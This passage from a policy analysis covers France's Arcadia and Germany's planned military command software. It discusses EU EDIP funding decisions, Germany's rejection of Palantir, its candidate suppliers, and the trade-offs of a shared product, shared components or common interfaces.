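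According to the German notes, France in particular criticised the decision. It had some grounds, because neither clarity nor maturity is among the regulation's criteria. The Commission could reply that it cannot judge whether a project's benefits outweigh its costs until it knows what the project is for.

According to the notes, Brussels had also initially earmarked €3.3 million in grants for Arcadia, and France tried unsuccessfully to keep the money. The sum would pay perhaps 30 engineers for a year. It is about 1% of the €325 million that EDIP sets aside for projects of common interest, according to the EEAS's *Commission adopts €1.5 billion work programme*. It is a far smaller share of a programme that La Lettre values in billions. Losing the grants will not delay Arcadia, but France also lost a chance to show that other countries consider the software European.

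The Commission sees "solid potential" in the four proposals. They can be resubmitted in a later round, and the Commission wrote that they may receive EDIP money for further development in the meantime. Germany's participation would strengthen France's application, which gives Germany some influence over Arcadia's terms. American hardware could be another obstacle, because components from outside the EU and its associated countries may make up no more than 35% of estimated component costs in purchases that EDIP supports. If France included field servers with American AI chips in the project, the chips alone could use up much of that allowance.

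The decision came two weeks before the July declaration, so both governments presumably knew about it when they named Arcadia alongside "comparable German solutions". That wording may have suited France better than it appears to, because including German products would address the Commission's point about variety.

### What Germany is considering instead

Germany has published little about its own platform, and most of what outsiders know comes from Daum. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project* reports that he confirmed the decision on 28 April. Digital Today adds that his objection to industry staff was not a criticism of the software's technical performance. He also acknowledged that Germany already uses analysis that NATO and some allies produce with Maven. The exclusion keeps Palantir away from Germany's national data but does not end German reliance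 on Maven.

osna.fm's *German Military Rejects Palantir, Pivots to Domestic and European Tech* lists the Bundeswehr's three candidates at that time: Almato, a Stuttgart subsidiary of the IT firm Datagroup; Orcrist, a Berlin start-up; and ChapsVision. Harici's *German military rejects Palantir partnership over data sovereignty concerns* reports that the Bundeswehr planned to test their software in the summer and sign a contract before the end of the year. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told Politico that suitable European suppliers exist but would need two to three years to reach the necessary size. If he is right, the winner will have to grow while delivering the platform.

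In September Daum told the newspaper Handelsblatt that the Bundeswehr was examining 30 AI tools for faster battlefield decisions, according to a Reuters report in Prothom Alo, *German military evaluating 30 AI tool for introduction from 2027*. Most came from German companies, and ChapsVision was among the few foreign ones. In November a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Germany had a shortlist of "a handful".

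The number of candidates went from three in April to 30 in September and a handful in November, which is hard to explain as one competition. Perhaps the three were bidding to supply the platform that stores and combines the data, and the 30 are programs that could run on it. The Bundeswehr may also have widened its search after the summer tests. The distinction between platform and program matters for cooperation with France, because Germany could more easily share a program than the platform it runs on.

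The Next Web's *Germany is evaluating 30 AI tools for its military* warns that the Bundeswehr could end up in 2028 with capable tools that do not work together. If all 30 exchanged data directly with one another, they would need 435 gateways. The Bundeswehr will not buy all of them, but it needs to choose the data layer early so that the tools it does buy can connect to it.

In November the Munich defence company Helsing presented another possible candidate, Clarity, which Reuters describes as military intelligence software. It belongs to a group of products that search large amounts of data for threats and recommend action, including attacks. Clarity is probably the best-known German product arguably comparable to Arcadia, but it is unclear whether it covers a staff's planning and orders or is on the shortlist. It is also very new, so there is no public evidence for comparing its performance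 with Arcadia's.

The person who described the shortlist said the products should meet about 80% of Germany's needs within a year, while keeping national data under German control. The estimate is hard to interpret without knowing what the missing 20% includes, because a staff could manage for some time without software that drafts orders, but not without rules on who may read each record.

Germany had apparently not awarded the contract by 17 November, when The Jerusalem Post published the Reuters report that the country was still choosing from its shortlist. Daum expects a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full introduction in 2028. Even a contract signed at the end of December would leave only three to six months for the prototype. This schedule is very close to Arcadia's, so if both countries keep to their plans, each will have committed to its own system before the other has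 a finished one to offer.

### Interest from other countries

Justel said in June that several European partners were interested in Arcadia, as Aliyeva reports, and the French military has begun presenting it to allies. He did not name the partners, and none of the reports describes an order from another country.

The Netherlands is the most obvious potential customer because it has a two-year plan to replace Palantir and its armed forces are already meeting suppliers. Boswijk, the arms procurement minister, told Reuters that Europe has a lot of AI knowledge but "it's very fragmented". The Dutch Army has placed its combat brigades in German divisions, so it has a strong reason to choose the software that works best with Germany's system. If Germany decides against Arcadia, France could therefore lose the Netherlands as a potential customer too.

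### Three ways to share a backbone

The two governments could build one common product, share some components, or connect separate national systems through common interfaces. The table shows who would control each arrangement.

| | One common product | Shared components | Common interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | The lead country, or all members by agreement | Whoever maintains the component; a country with the code and the rights could make its own | Each country for its own system; all members for the interface |
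| Data | Each country, if it runs its own servers | Each country, except for what it puts in a shared library | Each country, which decides what to send |
| Money | A joint budget | A separate budget for each component | National budgets, plus a small joint one for standards and tests |
| Main weakness | Disputes over control and work | Dependence on whoever maintains the component | Countries pay for the same functions more than once |

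#### One common product

If Germany adopted Arcadia as it is, France would control the updates, which the German notes all but rule out. The alternative is joint ownership, in which the members decide together. The EU has already funded an attempt at a common system, the European Command and Control System (EC2). According to ASDNews' *Smart Textiles, C2 and Radar* (2024), the Spanish company Indra leads 19 participants from 13 countries, with an EU grant of roughly €30 million over two years. That is about €1.6 million per participant, which is enough for useful development but not for a system that whole armies could use in a war. EC2 is also meant for the EU's own missions, which are usually much smaller than a corps at war.

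Joint ownership becomes harder as more countries join. If each country independently approved 90% of proposed updates, two countries would both approve 81% of them, while 13 countries would all approve only about a quarter. A majority vote would avoid deadlock, but outvoted countries would have to accept changes to their own command systems.

The joint fighter, part of FCAS, failed partly because its contractors all had to agree, and their disputes stalled the work. Archambault (2026), in *The Restructuring of FCAS*, mostly blames the governments, which never settled what the aircraft was for. In September 2025, eight years after the project began, the head of Dassault told a parliamentary commission that there was still no agreement on the aircraft's size. France wanted an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier, and Germany needed neither capability.

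Other parts of FCAS had fewer conflicts. For the engine, the sensors and the combat cloud, which was to link aircraft and drones, each main company controlled its own share of the work. Some of the people Archambault interviewed thought this arrangement could limit technical progress. Work on these parts still stopped because the next stage depended on the fighter.

The comparison with Arcadia is only partly fair. Partners sharing an aircraft must agree on one size, but French and German staffs could use different versions of the same program, and the German version could leave out a function that only France wanted. Copying software also costs almost nothing, so there would be no production lines to divide between the two countries. However, command software is harder to share in one respect, because it changes every few weeks or months and the partners would have to keep agreeing for as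 long as they used it.

#### Shared components

France and Germany could instead share the parts they both need and build the rest separately. Labelled images would be a good start, because both armies need to recognise the same Russian vehicles and neither has many examples. If Germany did not want to hand over secret images, it could share a recognition model trained on them. However, a skilled recipient can sometimes work out details of the images from the model.

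The EU has also funded work on a larger component. The European Commission's *EDOCC* (2023) describes a project to design a shared cloud platform for military operations, produce a first catalogue of services and identify suitable standards. The EU provided €40 million of the €42.3 million cost. The money covers studies and design, so armies would still have to pay for a working version.

A shared data layer is further away. The European Defence Agency plans one by 2030 for sensitive exchanges between national authorities, according to Digital Watch's *EU plans a secure military data space by 2030*. It appears to be one of the four projects that the Commission judged in July to be not yet ready.

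Who has the source code largely determines whether a shared component creates a new dependence. Hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026) reports that in November Helsing gave the German procurement office the code of MissionOSBw, the core of the German software for connecting combat aircraft. France and Germany could demand the code for every component they share, and the right to change it, so that either could continue alone after a disagreement.

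The two countries could also end up sharing a component without any agreement between their governments. ChapsVision is competing for work on Arcadia and has been a candidate for the German platform. If it won both, French and German staffs might store their data in closely related software. That would make exchanging data easier, but a single security flaw could affect both armies.

#### Common interfaces

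Under this arrangement, France keeps Arcadia, Germany keeps its own platform, and the two exchange selected records in an agreed format. Each country can update its system at any time, as long as it doesn't change the interface. NATO's FMN standards already cover part of what the interface would need, and France and Germany could add the kinds of record that FMN doesn't cover.

The evidence favours this form. It meets both German conditions, a national platform and data exchange with France, and fits the two countries' schedules because neither has to wait for the other. Both countries' purchasing policies are also moving towards open systems. hartpunkt's *MOSA* (2026) reports that the Bundeswehr has been applying a modular open architecture in its weapons projects for some months. The DGA is rewriting its contract clauses to require open systems. These policies don't guarantee that French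 and German systems will be compatible, since the two countries could choose different open standards.

Common interfaces also require the least political agreement of any form of sharing, which is partly why they look achievable. But two governments that want to avoid difficult decisions could use them to call almost anything a shared backbone. France and Germany would each pay for their own version of functions such as maps and search. Smaller countries would find it harder to afford a separate system. If a command system cost €1 billion to develop whatever the size of the army, a force of 200,000 would pay €5,000 per soldier and one of 40,000 would pay €25,000. The Netherlands would probably do better to buy a product or join a partner's system than to develop its own.

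France and Germany could reduce the waste by using common interfaces and sharing a few components, such as image libraries and tools for checking access labels. A common product seems unlikely until both national systems are in use and one has proved clearly better.

The interface needs attention first, because changing it will become more expensive once staffs on both sides depend on their own formats. A German prototype and a deployable Arcadia are both due around mid-2027, so the two armies could test the interface that summer. A French brigade could send its tracks and orders to a German division, lose the connection for several hours and then reconnect. Engineers could then count how many records still matched.
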